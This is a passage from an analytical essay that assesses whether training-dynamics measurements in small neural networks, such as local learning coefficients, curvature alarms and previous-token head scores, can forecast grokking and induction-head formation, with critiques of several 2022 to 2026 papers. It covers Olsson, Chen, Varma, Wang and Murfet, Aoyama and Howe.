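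λ(V, q′) = −lim log₂ [vol(ε/2) / vol(ε)], as ε goes to 0

In the earlier two-weight example, halving the tolerance halves the disc's area, so the ratio is 1/2 and λ is again 1.

The curves for different heads start out similar and drift apart during training. Wang and colleagues grouped them with K-means, a standard method that puts curves that are close together in the same cluster. The clusters matched the heads' functions. Induction heads clustered together, as did previous-token heads and the heads that memorise common token combinations. This is impressive because the LLC calculation contains no description of what an induction head does.

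However, they classified the heads by their behaviour at the end of training and clustered curves that covered all of training. The result shows that a head's full curve can be used to tell what type of head it has become. A forecast would use only the first part of the curve, say up to step 5,000, to identify which heads will later become induction heads. Since the curves are similar at first, it isn't obvious that this would work.

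Wang and colleagues did make another kind of prediction. They expected the refined LLC of the induction heads to be higher on computer code than on ordinary text, because code is very repetitive, and it was. The model's two induction heads had almost identical values on ordinary text, but one had a much higher value on code, suggesting that it had specialised in patterns common in code. To check, they ablated (disabled) each head and looked at which predictions worsened most. Without the head that had scored higher on code, the model did worst on repeated patterns with punctuation and special characters.

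Wang and colleagues used similar checks for a circuit that nobody had described before. Some heads in the lower layer seemed to stop predicting simple token combinations and start passing information to the upper layer. When they disrupted only what these heads passed to an upper-layer head that closes brackets, the model got worse at closing nested brackets. This effect appeared at about the point in training where the refined LLC had suggested a change in the lower heads' role.

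The interpretation could have failed these tests, but they only tested claims about what a part does in a model that already exists. An ablation shows whether disabling a head makes the model's prediction worse at a given checkpoint. It doesn't show whether someone with only the earlier checkpoints would have expected that head to form, or how often the same early signs appear without such a head forming later.

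Ablations on a finished model are limited even as tests of function. Saphra's essay points out that removing a structure may do damage even if the network no longer relies on it, because it has become entangled with the rest. A structure may also have been essential for reaching the final solution but no longer be needed. Among 25 independently trained BERT models, those with more grammar-like attention had neither lower loss nor better grammar scores. The link appeared only when the researchers followed models through training, and became convincing only when they intervened in the training.

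### An early-warning law that needs the answer as input

Several papers from 2026 explicitly talk about early warning. *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry* (Xu, 2026) proposes a warning signal based on how much the order of the training data matters. The test updates the network's weights on two small batches of training examples, first A and then B, then returns to the starting weights and repeats the updates in the opposite order. If the loss landscape is flat or evenly sloped, both orders lead to the same weights. The commutator defect is the distance between the two end points divided by the product of the sizes of the two updates, and it roughly measures how curved the landscape has become.

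Xu's alarm is triggered when the defect first exceeds both 20 and ten times its average early value. Grokking counts as complete when test accuracy stays at 98% or more for three evaluations in a row. Xu tested this on two toy tasks, SCAN and Dyck. In SCAN, the network translates commands such as "jump twice" into sequences of actions, and in Dyck it predicts how deeply nested each position is in a string of brackets.

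The alarm rule came from earlier work on modular arithmetic, so it wasn't fitted to these runs. On SCAN, 12 of 13 runs grokked, and the alarm came first in 11 of them. Xu reports this as 11 out of 11, counting only the runs in which the alarm sounded. Under the scoring described earlier, the other run that grokked is a miss, so the figure is 11 out of 12. On Dyck, 15 of 16 runs grokked. The list of individual runs shows an alarm before grokking in all 15, although Xu's text counts 14.

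Xu then fitted a law to the 11 SCAN runs:

lead time = 0.149 × (grokking time)^1.18

The fit looks excellent, with an R² of 0.990 out of a possible 1. Because the exponent is above 1, Xu concludes that the warning window grows faster than the length of the run.

The formula can't hold for long runs. The lead time is the grokking time minus the step at which the alarm was triggered, so it can't exceed the grokking time. But the formula gives a lead time longer than the grokking time whenever the grokking time is above about 39,200 steps. Xu's slowest run took 115,000 steps and had a measured lead time of 112,000. The formula gives about 139,600, which would put the alarm about 24,600 steps before training began. The law Xu fitted for Dyck has the same problem above about 51,000 steps, and the slowest Dyck run took longer than that.

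A simpler account is that the alarm always sounds early. On SCAN it came between steps 700 and 3,000, while grokking came anywhere between steps 1,700 and 115,000. If the alarm step hardly varies, the lead time is roughly the grokking time with a small number taken off, and the two will correlate closely whatever the defect measures. Suppose the alarm had sounded at its average step, about 1,470, in every run. The resulting lead times would be off by about 520 steps on average, compared with about 3,000 for Xu's law. Most of the law's error comes from the slowest run, but the constant does better without that run too, at about 420 steps against 550. (It does worse than the law on the two fastest runs.)

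A more serious problem is that the law takes the grokking time as its input, which is what a developer wants to know. A developer who sees the alarm at step 1,500 could try to solve the equation for the grokking time, but it has two solutions, at about 4,700 steps and about 29,300. If the alarm comes after roughly step 2,400, as it did in the slowest run, there is no solution. Two of Xu's runs with the same learning rate triggered the alarm at step 1,500, but one grokked at step 4,000 and the other at step 16,000.

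The size of the lead also depends heavily on how Xu defines grokking. Later in the paper, Xu counts a run as grokked when its test accuracy first reaches 95%. The table compares the two definitions for the same seeds and learning rates.

| Task and seed | Alarm step | Lead to 98%, sustained | Lead to first 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dyck, 42 | 200 | 2,700 | 400 |
| Dyck, 137 | 200 | 4,200 | 1,200 |
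| Dyck, 2024 | 200 | 7,300 | 800 |
| SCAN, 42 | 700 | 5,800 | 2,300 |
| SCAN, 137 | 1,700 | 5,300 | 2,300 |
| SCAN, 2024 | 1,000 | 6,200 | 1,500 |

Under the looser definition, the average lead on Dyck falls from about 4,700 steps to 800, so much of the apparent warning time comes after the network has learned most of the task. Both definitions are valid, and Xu has a good reason for using the stricter one, since accuracy on Dyck can swing up and down at high learning rates.

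Xu trained six control networks without weight decay, a setting that steadily shrinks the weights and that these tasks need in order to grok. None of the six grokked, and Xu reports this as no false positives. This shows only that the controls were suitable. Calculating a false-alarm rate requires the number of controls in which the alarm went off, which Xu does not give. False alarms are a concern because Xu mentions that in the earlier modular arithmetic work, this kind of curvature grew by a factor of 30 to 50 in networks that never grokked. Growth on that scale would satisfy the tenfold part of the alarm rule.

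Xu also intervened in training, and the results support the claim that the curvature is involved in grokking. Suppressing the updates associated with the defect delayed or prevented grokking on both tasks. Amplifying the defect sped up grokking on Dyck. On SCAN, mild amplification helped, but strong amplification kept the network from grokking within its training budget. However, a process can be necessary for grokking and still be a poor warning sign if it also occurs in networks that never grok.

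### A partial step, and a feature lottery

*Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation* (2026) comes closer to a usable forecast. Spectral entropy measures how evenly variation is spread across directions. The paper fits a formula that predicts the number of steps left before grokking from the current entropy, so it uses only what a developer could measure at the time. The formula explains about half of the variance (R² = 0.543).

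Another test left out one of ten seeds, fitted the formula to the other nine and predicted the missing one. This guards against overfitting. However, all the runs in the fit had grokked, so the formula predicts when grokking will happen only for runs that will grok. The reported advance warning, about 12,000 steps on average, is counted from the first step at which the forecast was within 20% of the actual grokking time. Nobody could identify that step during training, because doing so requires knowing when grokking happened.

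Yang (2026), in *Feature Lottery?*, makes a claim about what is settled early in training. The claim concerns sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks trained to break a language model's internal activity into simpler features. Yang trained one with 2,048 features on a frozen copy of a small Pythia model. For each feature, Yang took the 100 tokens that activated it most and computed its purity, the share of those tokens belonging to the most common part of speech. A feature that responds only to nouns has a purity of 1, and a hundred random tokens would score about 0.22.

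After 1,000 of 20,000 training steps, Yang ranked the features by purity. The top tenth ended training with an average purity of 0.82 and the bottom tenth with 0.47. Features chosen at random would have averaged about 0.58. Across all features, the rank correlation between early and final purity was 0.41, and it stayed positive for dictionaries of 256 to 8,192 features. Yang also checked that very common words weren't causing the result.

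Unlike Xu's law, the ranking doesn't require data from later in training, so anyone could rank the features of a new autoencoder at step 1,000 and check the result later. But Yang compared early and final purity within the same finished runs. Of the three early measures Yang tried, only purity predicted final purity well, so a proper test would fix that choice and apply it to fresh runs. The correlation is also not very surprising, since it is between early and later values of the same measure. And the lottery only concerns which features of the autoencoder will be easy to read, because the language model was frozen throughout and learned nothing new.

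The same paper offers a second signal, which does apply to networks that are learning. Yang attaches a simple clustering model to a network's internal activity and tracks a ratio that passes 1 when a single cluster becomes unstable and can split. In the grokking experiments, the ratio passed 1 within the first 60 steps in all 15 runs, thousands of steps before test accuracy changed. But three of those runs had no weight decay and did not grok in 50,000 steps. The ratio passed 1 just as early in them and ended higher than in any network that grokked, so passing 1 did not distinguish the runs that grokked from those that didn't.

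Yang recognises that the crossing shows only that a network has become able to grok, and argues that the ratio and the weight decay together predict whether and when it will. But it seems a developer could make the same forecast from the weight decay alone. Grokking took about 8,900 steps at the highest weight decay and about 147,000 at the lowest nonzero setting, while the ratio passed 1 at almost the same step at every setting.

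Yang also tried using the ratio to monitor the health of image models, where it moved away from its normal course about eight epochs (passes through the data) before the model's performance did. Yang says that the thresholds were "chosen post-hoc" and that each condition had only one seed. The ratio also moved early both in an altered run that finished at 25% accuracy and in one that finished at 70%, compared with 55% for the normal run. So even if the lead time holds up, a developer could learn from the ratio that something had changed but not whether the change was harmful.

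### The case for looking back

Barez and colleagues conclude that nearly all demonstrations of internal changes leading to changes in behaviour are retrospective, including the LLC work. Their description of the evidence seems right. They want prospective validation before anyone treats such signals as reliable. Howe makes a similar complaint about another set of proposed warning signs. These were tested on four kinds of transition, but came with no lead times, false-alarm rate or comparison with simpler forecasts.

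Retrospective research is still useful because it finds the signals that registered forecasts depend on. Nobody could have guessed from first principles that previous-token heads are the signal to watch, and Howe's alarm for induction heads builds on Olsson's observations. Retrospective research also takes less compute, since one set of saved checkpoints can be used to try hundreds of candidate measurements, while each prospective test needs new training runs.

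Old checkpoints can also rule out a signal as a general precursor. In modular arithmetic and on Dyck, Xu found that the path of the weights began to spread into more directions before the network grokked, which looked like another warning sign. On SCAN, however, the path was still narrowing when the network grokked. This one counterexample refutes the claim that the spreading always comes before grokking, so the test didn't need to be registered in advance.

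Success on old data is much weaker evidence, because the researcher has usually tried several measurements and kept the one that worked. Howe also had a candidate signal that worked on old data and needed no labels or prior knowledge of the circuit, but it failed a confirmation test.

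## Can the theory predict what happens when training is changed?

In several cases, the theory can predict what happens. Researchers have worked out how a structure forms, used that explanation to choose a change to the architecture, the loss or the data, and found that the new training runs mostly went as they expected.

Predicting the effect of a change in training is a stronger test than matching curves from old checkpoints. Induction heads and in-context learning appear together, but both might depend on something else, such as the model having finished learning common word pairs. If a researcher changes only what induction heads need, and in-context learning still appears when they do, that explanation becomes much less likely. The researcher also has to predict the result of a run that nobody has done yet.

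However, none of the papers discussed here points to a dated record of predictions made before the experiments, so readers have to trust the authors about what they expected. Correct predictions are also stronger evidence when they are surprising, and some of these weren't very surprising.

### Supplying half of the induction circuit

In their 2022 study, Catherine Olsson and colleagues changed the architecture so that a model no longer needed previous-token heads. An attention head works by comparing a query, computed at the current position, with a key computed at each earlier position. In the first layer, the key at a position normally contains no information about the token before it. Olsson's group mixed each key with the one before:

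new key at position j = s · kⱼ + (1 − s) · kⱼ₋₁

Each head learns its own value of s, between 0 and 1. With these "smeared keys", a head can attend to the position whose previous token was B without relying on an earlier layer.

If induction heads drive in-context learning, one-layer models, which ordinarily can't form induction heads, should now learn in context. Deeper models should do so earlier, because they can skip a stage in building the circuit. Olsson's group found both effects.

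The one-layer result is more striking because ordinary one-layer models never show the jump. The experiment also gives a causal reason to watch previous-token heads, since supplying what they provide made the transition happen earlier. But the prediction covered only the direction of the shift, not how many steps earlier the transition would come. Smeared keys also make it easier for a model to learn any mechanism that relies on neighbouring tokens, so the result doesn't prove that induction heads are the only mechanism that matters.

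### Suppressing grammar-like attention

Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023), in *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, tried to stop a structure from forming. This is the BERT research that Saphra's essay describes, in which some attention heads come to link grammatically related words shortly before grammar scores jump. The paper's name for the pattern is syntactic attention structure. To control it, Chen and colleagues added a term to the loss:

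loss = usual loss + λ · (sum of γ over all linked pairs of words)

A separate program parsed the training text to find the linked pairs, such as an adjective and its noun. For each pair, γ is the largest attention weight between the two words. A positive λ penalises this attention and a negative λ rewards it.

Chen and colleagues suppressed the attention pattern throughout training, with three random seeds, and the jump in grammar scores did not occur. This suggests that the pattern is more than a by-product of learning grammar. Each item in the grammar test is a pair of sentences, and the model passes if it rates the acceptable one as more probable.

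This is good evidence that the model needs the attention pattern while it learns. Removing heads from a finished model can't show that. However, the penalty discourages every head from attending to related words. A model that can hardly use an adjective when it predicts the noun will probably do badly on grammar, whether or not models normally learn grammar through specialised heads.

Other results were less expected. Rewarding the pattern lowered the loss early in training but produced a worse model later. When Chen and colleagues suppressed the pattern, the loss dropped sharply at about step 6,000, earlier than the usual drop, and for a while the model did better than a normal one. They concluded that the grammar heads compete with some other useful strategy, and that briefly suppressing the pattern might therefore help.

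To test this, they suppressed the pattern for the first 3,000 steps and then removed the penalty. The model later outperformed a normally trained one, even well after both had acquired the grammar heads, although the advantage stopped being significant after longer training. Suppressing the pattern past the early drop did lasting damage and kept the heads from forming even after the penalty was removed. The first experiment led to a new prediction that mostly held, but they found the harm from suppressing the pattern for too long only by running the experiments.

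### Predicting that a network will forget

In *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023) predicted two behaviours that, as far as they knew, nobody had reported before. Their theory is about the size of the weights and does not use the LLC, so its success is not evidence for singular learning theory in particular.

They start from the idea that a network can fit its training data with a memorising circuit, a generalising circuit or a mixture of the two. Training with weight decay minimises

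loss = prediction error + (α/2) · ‖θ‖²

where ‖θ‖ is the overall size of the weights and α sets the strength of the decay. Once a circuit gets the training examples right, larger weights make its answers more confident and reduce the error, but they also raise the second term. A circuit is efficient if it gives confident answers with small weights. Varma and colleagues propose that grokking happens when the generalising circuit is more efficient but slower to learn. The network memorises first, and training then gradually shifts weight to the generalising circuit.

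A simulation tested this logic using two fixed lookup tables in place of learned circuits, one that generalises and one that memorises. When the generalising table was more efficient but learned more slowly, the test loss fell late, as in grokking. When the generalising table was less efficient, the test loss never fell. When both tables were learned at the same speed, the test loss fell immediately.

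The new predictions follow from how efficiency depends on the amount of training data. A memorising circuit has to store nearly every added example, so it becomes less efficient as the training set grows. A generalising circuit already gets the new examples right and doesn't have to change. At some critical size the two circuits should be equally efficient, and below that size the network should memorise.

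If an experimenter continues training a grokked network on a dataset well below the critical size, the network should go back to memorising and its test accuracy should collapse. Varma and colleagues call this ungrokking. Networks often forget old skills when they train on new material, but this collapse should happen even if the experimenter only removes examples. It should also set in sharply around the critical size, and the final test accuracy should not depend on the strength of the weight decay.

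The other prediction concerns datasets close to the critical size. If both circuits survive, test accuracy should rise late, as in ordinary grokking, but stop partway. They call this semi-grokking. They observed both behaviours, and in their example of semi-grokking, test accuracy stopped at 83%.

Ungrokking was the riskier prediction. The analysis allowed for either a mixture of the circuits near the critical size or complete dominance by one of them, so a failure to find semi-grokking would not have refuted the theory. If grokked networks had kept their accuracy on tiny datasets, that would have been strong evidence against it. Ungrokking is therefore the most impressive success here, although the argument shows only that a critical size should exist and does not give its value.

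### Choosing data to steer a circuit

Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, tested the narrow programme's own measurements in this way. Patterning means using susceptibilities backwards, to go from a desired change in the model to the data that should produce it:

Δμ = χ · Δh, and so Δh = χ⁺ · Δμ

Δh lists the changes in the weight on each piece of data, Δμ lists the resulting changes in the measurements on the model's parts, and χ is the table of susceptibilities that connects them. The pseudo-inverse of that table, χ⁺, gives the smallest change in these weights that produces the desired result.

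Wang and Murfet first applied this to the induction circuit of the 3-million-weight language model that Hoogland and colleagues had studied. They measured the susceptibility of its 16 attention heads to a large sample of training tokens and looked for the main directions in which the responses varied. As Baker and colleagues had found, the second of these directions separates tokens that complete a repeated pair from the rest. Wang and Murfet then trained new models from scratch, multiplying the loss on those tokens by 0, 1, 2 or 4, with four models for each setting. They predicted that the higher weights would make the induction circuit form sooner and that a weight of zero would delay or prevent it.

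The results went in the predicted direction. At a weight of zero, almost no induction heads formed, and the heads' susceptibility to repeated pairs was about a tenth of its normal size. At weights of 2 and 4, the circuit formed earlier and ended up stronger. The normal models typically had one induction head and sometimes two, while those at weight 4 often had three. Wang and Murfet show the speed-up as curves without giving a number of steps, and the theory did not predict one.

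This success is unsurprising, because anyone who knows what an induction head does would expect fewer of them when training doesn't reward a model for completing repeated pairs. Wang and Murfet didn't compare their method with the obvious alternative of searching the text for repeated pairs and reweighting those. Their method also used about 500 times as much computation as training the model.

Their other experiment is more informative. They trained small transformers to tell whether a string of brackets is properly nested. The training data left out every string that has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets but isn't properly nested, so a network can get every training example right either by checking the nesting or just by counting the brackets of each type. Testing the network on the omitted strings shows which rule it has learned, because only a network that counts would accept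 them.

Both rules fit the training data perfectly, so an ideal Bayesian learner would prefer the one with the lower LLC. Wang and Murfet measured how each of 1,024 training examples affected the LLC of networks that had learned each rule. Strings that were correctly nested except for two extra closing brackets, such as (()))), seemed to raise the LLC of the nesting solution. Strings whose numbers of opening and closing brackets differed by two, and in which the running count of closing brackets exceeded that of opening brackets for more of their length, seemed to raise the LLC of the counting solution. Wang and Murfet then built two new datasets, one rich in each kind of string, and trained 100 networks on each dataset.

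| Training data | Predicted shift | Mean accuracy on the omitted strings |
|---|---|---|
| Original | none | 0.310 |
| More "almost nested" strings | towards counting | 0.004 |
| More "almost equal" strings | towards nesting | 0.497 |

Higher accuracy means that more networks checked nesting. With the "almost nested" strings, all 100 networks learned to count. Both shifts went in the predicted direction, but the shift with the "almost equal" strings had a different cause than predicted. Wang and Murfet expected those strings to raise the LLC of the counting solution. Instead, the LLC fell for both solutions, and it fell much further for nesting.

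This failure affects only the first of the argument's two steps. That step uses susceptibilities to predict how new data will change each solution's LLC, and it was wrong for one of the two datasets. The second step uses the LLCs to predict which solution training will favour, and it was right for both. This second step bears on Levine's open question about which solutions gradient descent picks. Correct predictions on two datasets for one toy task are modest support, but they could easily have been wrong.

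Wang and Murfet suggest that the changes may have been too large for a method that assumes very small ones. That seems plausible, since they removed more than a third of the improperly nested examples to build one dataset and about two thirds to build the other. But a visible effect requires changes of some size, and the theory doesn't specify how large they can be before the forecasts fail.

### Dating induction heads from the training settings

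All these predictions concern direction. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, give a formula for when induction heads form. Its inputs are the batch size B (how many pieces of text the model processes in each update) and the context length C (how many tokens each piece contains):

U = e^13.263 · B^(−0.369) · C^(−0.616)

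U is the number of updates before induction heads start to form. Larger batches and longer contexts both reduce U, apparently because each update uses more text. Model size had no significant effect on U.

Aoyama and colleagues fitted the formula to 35 models after training had finished. They report a correlation of 0.986 between predicted and observed dates, both counted in tokens. The number of tokens is the number of updates times the batch size times the context length, so the batch size and context length appear on both sides of the comparison. Even a rule that predicted the same number of updates for every model would get a high correlation. For the two-layer models, the logarithms of that rule's predictions would have a correlation of about 0.98 with the logarithms of the formula's predictions.

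Their cross-validation is a better guide. They fitted the formula to 28 models and used it to predict the number of updates for the other seven. It explained between 77% and 93% of the variance, depending on which models they left out. That is still a good fit for such a simple formula.

They also trained six configurations with three seeds each. The table compares the formula's dates with the average across the three seeds. The last column gives the standard deviation between seeds.

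| Batch size | Context length | Updates, by formula | Updates, observed | Spread between seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 64 | 16,000 | 20,300 | 15% |
| 16 | 256 | 6,800 | 6,700 | 16% |
| 16 | 1,024 | 2,900 | 3,200 | 7% |
| 16 | 2,048 | 1,900 | 2,900 | 2% |
| 128 | 1,024 | 1,350 | 970 | 5% |
| 512 | 1,024 | 810 | 810 | 8% |

In four of the six rows, the formula's error is larger than the spread between seeds. A team that has already trained a few models with the same settings would usually predict better from those models' average date, so the formula is useful when the settings are new. The observed dates are also imprecise, because Aoyama and colleagues saved few checkpoints late in training. In the fifth row, the heads started to form sometime between two checkpoints about 760 updates apart.

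The formula gives the same date for every seed because batch size and context length don't vary between seeds. So it can't show which of three runs will be early. Forecasting that requires a measurement from the run itself, as in Howe's programme.

The fitted formula also can't predict whether induction heads will form at all. For a batch size of 16 and a context length of 16, it predicts that they will form after about 38,000 updates. Aoyama and colleagues trained such a model for nearly 4 million updates, and no induction heads appeared. They left models with very short contexts out of the fit for this reason.

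They deal with this question separately, using two statistics of repeated word pairs. Frequency, P_A, is the share of tokens that have already occurred in the same piece of text. Reliability, P_B, is how often such a token is followed by the same token as before. They trained 60 models on artificial text with different values of the two and fitted a curve to the strength of the best induction head at the end. The boundary where the fitted strength is one half is

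P_B = 0.156 · P_A^(−0.378)

If a tenth of the tokens are repeats, for example, the reliability has to be about 0.37. Strength depends more than twice as heavily on reliability as on frequency, so a few reliable repeats contribute more to it than many unreliable ones.

The timing formula doesn't include these statistics. When Aoyama and colleagues varied the share of text with repeated pairs, the heads strengthened faster or slower, but when they started to form did not change significantly. This seems to conflict with Wang and Murfet's finding that extra weight on repeated pairs makes the circuit form earlier. The two findings may be compatible, because heads that strengthen faster reach any given strength sooner, even if they start forming at the same time. A registered test could resolve this by specifying in advance whether "forms" means that the heads start to strengthen or that they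 reach a particular strength.

### Changing a known structure and noticing an unknown one

In each of these experiments, someone had already described the structure. Olsson's group knew which half of the induction circuit to supply. Chen and colleagues needed a parser to label the grammatical links they wanted to suppress. Varma and colleagues predicted a new behaviour, but they did so by reasoning about two circuits whose roles they already knew. Wang and Murfet needed finished networks that had learned each rule before they could steer the bracket task.

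An intervention also requires at least two training runs, one with the change and one without, and the developer of a large commercial model usually has only one. Knowing that a change would block a structure is useful once the developer suspects the structure is there. Predictions about what a model will learn from a particular fine-tuning dataset have the same limitation, since someone has to choose which effects to measure.

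Wang and Murfet hope that patterning could eventually keep dangerous structures from forming, for instance by requiring that no component respond to patterns of deception in the data. They acknowledge that it is hard to specify which structures are desirable and that the link between their measurements and safety needs more study. Setting such a requirement would also take examples of the deception.

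Susceptibilities could still help with structures that nobody has described, because the calculation finds the main directions of variation without labels. In the original language model, the direction associated with induction accounted for about 2% of the variation, and researchers could interpret it because they already knew what induction heads do. The next direction accounted for 0.5%. If it reflected an unfamiliar structure, researchers could use the same equation to choose which data to change to strengthen or weaken that structure, but they would still have to find out what it does.

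## Can a model's internals forecast when a structure will form?

Internals did forecast when a structure would form in one set of small language models, which Howe trained for *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*. In these models, previous-token heads formed roughly a thousand steps before induction heads, and the gap was consistent enough to predict when each model's induction heads would form. Howe fixed his prediction rule before training most of the models he tested it on, so this is the closest match so far to the registered timing forecast described earlier.

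### An artificial language with one use for previous-token heads

Howe trained two-layer transformers on artificial text. In his main language, the probability of each next token depends only on the current token. For instance, C might follow B 5% of the time, whatever came before B. A model that has learned these probabilities predicts non-repeated text as well as possible. But the training sequences also contain repeated passages, which a model can predict much better if it can copy.

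The event occurs when the copy advantage (the drop in loss that repetition brings) is at least 2 nats at two evaluations in a row. A nat is the unit of loss when it is calculated with natural logarithms. Lowering the loss by 2 nats multiplies the probability of the correct token by e², or about 7.4, for example from 5% to 37%. Requiring two evaluations prevents a single freak measurement from counting as the event.

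The alarm triggers when the previous-token score reaches 0.10. This score measures how much of a head's attention goes to the token just before the current one. The first version of the forecast adds a fixed number of steps to the alarm step.

In this language, a previous-token head is useful only as half of the induction circuit. The model can predict ordinary text from the current token alone, so knowing the token before it helps only in finding a repeat. Blocked runs without repetition are therefore an easy test of the alarm, because training does not favor forming the precursor in them. Howe later tested the alarm in a language where a previous-token head has other uses.

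### Thirty seeds of one model

Howe trained 30 models that differed only in their random seed. The rank correlation between alarm steps and event steps was 0.977. A rank correlation compares only the order of the runs, using the formula

ρ = 1 − 6 · Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where n is the number of runs and d is the difference between a run's place in the order of alarms and its place in the order of events. With 30 runs, a value of 0.977 means that the squared differences add up to about 103, so a typical run was about two places out.

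The median lead time was 975 steps. With that lead time, an alarm at step 5,480 would precede an event at about step 6,455, so about 85% of the training needed to reach the event would already be done.

A best-case rule based on the loss curve matched the correlation exactly, but its lead was only 50 steps, and the internal measurement gave nearly twenty times as much warning. Howe calls the loss rule's result a nowcast because the rule detects the event as it happens.

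Some of the 975-step lead comes from the choice of thresholds. The alarm goes off when a head puts a tenth of its attention on the previous token, but the event is counted only once the model copies well. A less strict definition of the event would shorten the lead, as it did for Xu's grokking alarm. The strict definition doesn't favour the internal signal over the loss rule, since both had to forecast the same event. A stronger baseline would be an alarm based on the copy advantage itself, with a lower threshold than the event's, say half a nat. A developer who already tests for copying could set such an alarm without looking inside the model.

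The internal signal also has to predict better than the calendar forecast, which gives every run the average date. The 30 events were spread over 1,750 steps, and Howe's forecast had a 300-step interval, about a sixth of that spread, so the previous-token score carries information about individual seeds at this configuration. However, the seeds varied only just enough to make the test worthwhile, exceeding the minimum variation Howe had registered by 0.01.

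Howe used 15 of the 30 seeds for calibration and held out the other 15. The interval contained the event in all 15 held-out runs, but even a useless signal would have a one-half chance of achieving this. With 15 calibration runs, the largest calibration error sets the margin, so every held-out error falls within it whenever the largest of the 30 errors is in the calibration half. The interval's narrowness is more impressive than its coverage. Howe also acknowledges that he was not blind to the calibration seeds, so the runs he trained afterwards are stronger evidence.

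### Two new configurations

Howe then froze the rule, published it in his code repository, and trained new models at two configurations he had not used before. He calls these tests blind because he fixed the rule before the runs existed. Nobody hid information from him during the analysis, whereas the organisers of a trial with implanted behaviours would.

The 300-step interval contained the event in 10 of 10 runs at one configuration and in 9 of 10 at the other. These runs are a harder test of the rule than the 15 held-out seeds because the conformal guarantee doesn't apply when the configuration changes.

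The samples are small, however, so the last column of the table gives the lowest true coverage that is still plausible at 95% confidence, calculated the same way as the earlier bound on false alarms. The last row is for a later version of the rule.

| Test | Rule | Events inside the interval | Lowest plausible coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out seeds, original configuration | alarm plus fixed gap | 15 of 15 | 82% |
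| One new configuration | alarm plus fixed gap | 10 of 10 | 74% |
| Another new configuration | alarm plus fixed gap | 9 of 10 | 61% |
| New learning rate | alarm times fixed ratio | 5 of 5 | 55% |

Across the two new configurations, 19 of 20 events fell inside the interval. Treating the configurations as one sample raises the lowest plausible coverage to 78%.

Howe later found that these two tests had been easier than they looked. Both changes left the pace of learning about the same, so a gap measured in steps still fitted. Registration kept him from tuning the rule to the results, but when he chose the changes, he had no way to know whether they would be a hard test of the rule.

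### When the precursor is useful for something else

In natural language, and probably in most data, knowing the previous token helps with more than copying. A model should expect different words after "King of" than after "kind of". Previous-token heads would therefore be useful even in a model that never learned to copy.

Howe built an artificial language with this feature, which he calls a trap language. The next token depends on the previous two, so the likely continuation might be C after A B but E after D B. To predict what follows B, the model needs information about the token before it, which a previous-token head supplies. Howe then blocked induction as before.

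The simple alarm went off in all 10 blocked runs. Each time, previous-token heads had formed because the language itself made them useful, but no induction heads followed. With 95% confidence, the true false-alarm rate in this language is at least 74%. Testing the alarm only in the original language would have shown no false alarms.

The false-alarm rate therefore depends on both the signal and the training data. The simple alarm would probably be less reliable outside the laboratory, because ordinary text seems much closer to the trap language than to the original one.

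The trap was hard to build. If the language was too difficult to learn, previous-token heads had no use and didn't form. If it contained too many other learnable patterns, even the unblocked models failed to develop induction before the training budget ran out. The second problem suggests that learnable patterns compete and that a capability can develop late because the model is learning something else.

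Howe's remedy is a combined alarm that goes off only if the previous-token signal and a graded behavioural signal, one that registers partial progress, are both present at the same evaluation. In the trap language, it raised no false alarms and its timing put the runs in exactly the right order (rank correlation 1.000). It also raised no false alarms in the original language. Across the two languages, Howe counts 33 blocked runs in which the appropriate version of the rule raised no false alarm.

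The combined alarm can't go off until the model's behaviour has already begun to change, whereas the reason to look inside was to learn something before behaviour showed it. The internal signal is now used only to confirm that a small change in behaviour is the start of the expected capability. Howe reports that the behavioural signal alone also gives false alarms in some settings, so the internal signal does contribute something.

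A perfect rank correlation doesn't measure how early the alarm came, as the loss rule showed. The alarms do still seem to have come somewhat before the event. In Howe's later analysis of runs in both languages, no valid alarm came later than about 90% of the way to the event.

Howe describes the combined alarm as a repair that came out of the trap test. If he settled on it after seeing the simple alarm fail, its clean record in that language needs to be repeated on fresh runs. The simple alarm failed on ten blocked runs, and even ten such runs without an alarm are compatible with a false-alarm rate of up to 26%.

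A test on ordinary text would need blocked runs trained on ordinary text, but removing all repetition would ruin the language. *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* offers a possible method. Its training regime, HAPAX, leaves the text unchanged but ignores the loss on any token that an induction head could have predicted, so training doesn't reward copying. The resulting models had fewer and weaker induction heads, and the usual sudden transition disappeared. Copying fell substantially but didn't vanish, so a forecaster would still have to check that each run stayed below the event threshold. Previous-token heads would remain useful for ordinary prediction, so they could still form in these runs and mislead a forecast that treats them as a sign that induction heads will follow.

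### From a fixed gap to a fixed ratio

Howe registered an experiment to find out why the gap was 975 steps. The gap may correspond to a fixed amount of text. If so, halving the batch size should double the gap in steps, because each step covers half as much text, and halving the learning rate should not change it. Another possibility is that the gap corresponds to a fixed amount of movement in the weights. In that case, halving the learning rate should double the gap, and the batch size should matter much less.

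Both guesses were wrong. Halving the learning rate multiplied the gap by 2.27, and halving the batch size multiplied it by 2.35. A gap of 975 steps would become about 2,200 or 2,300, so the fixed rule would forecast the event more than 1,200 steps too early, and an interval 300 steps wide would not include it.

Howe then looked back over all 80 runs with a valid alarm and noticed a steadier quantity, the fraction of the way to the event at which the alarm came. The median was 84.3%, with half of the runs between 82.5% and 86.5% and all of them between 73.9% and 89.8%. The runs included both languages and every configuration he had tried, and the slowest took about three times as long as the fastest to reach the event.

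Turning the fraction round gives a forecast:

event step ≈ 1.19 × alarm step

Xu also fitted a law to grokking that related the alarm to the event, but the law takes the grokking time as its input. Howe's formula can be applied with only the alarm step, which a developer knows as soon as the alarm is triggered.

Because Howe found the ratio after the fact, he labelled it exploratory and ran a new test. He registered an interval from 1.11 to 1.36 times the alarm step and trained five models at a learning rate he had not used before. All five events fell inside the interval, and a fresh set of blocked runs produced no false alarms.

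### How much the ratio test establishes

For an alarm at step 5,480, the new interval runs from about step 6,080 to about step 7,450, so the event could come anywhere from 600 to 2,000 steps after the alarm. The interval is 1,370 steps wide, more than four times the width of the old one. At the original configuration, the events of all 30 seeds were spread over only 1,750 steps, so a developer who knew that range would learn rather little from the new interval about which seeds were early and which were late.

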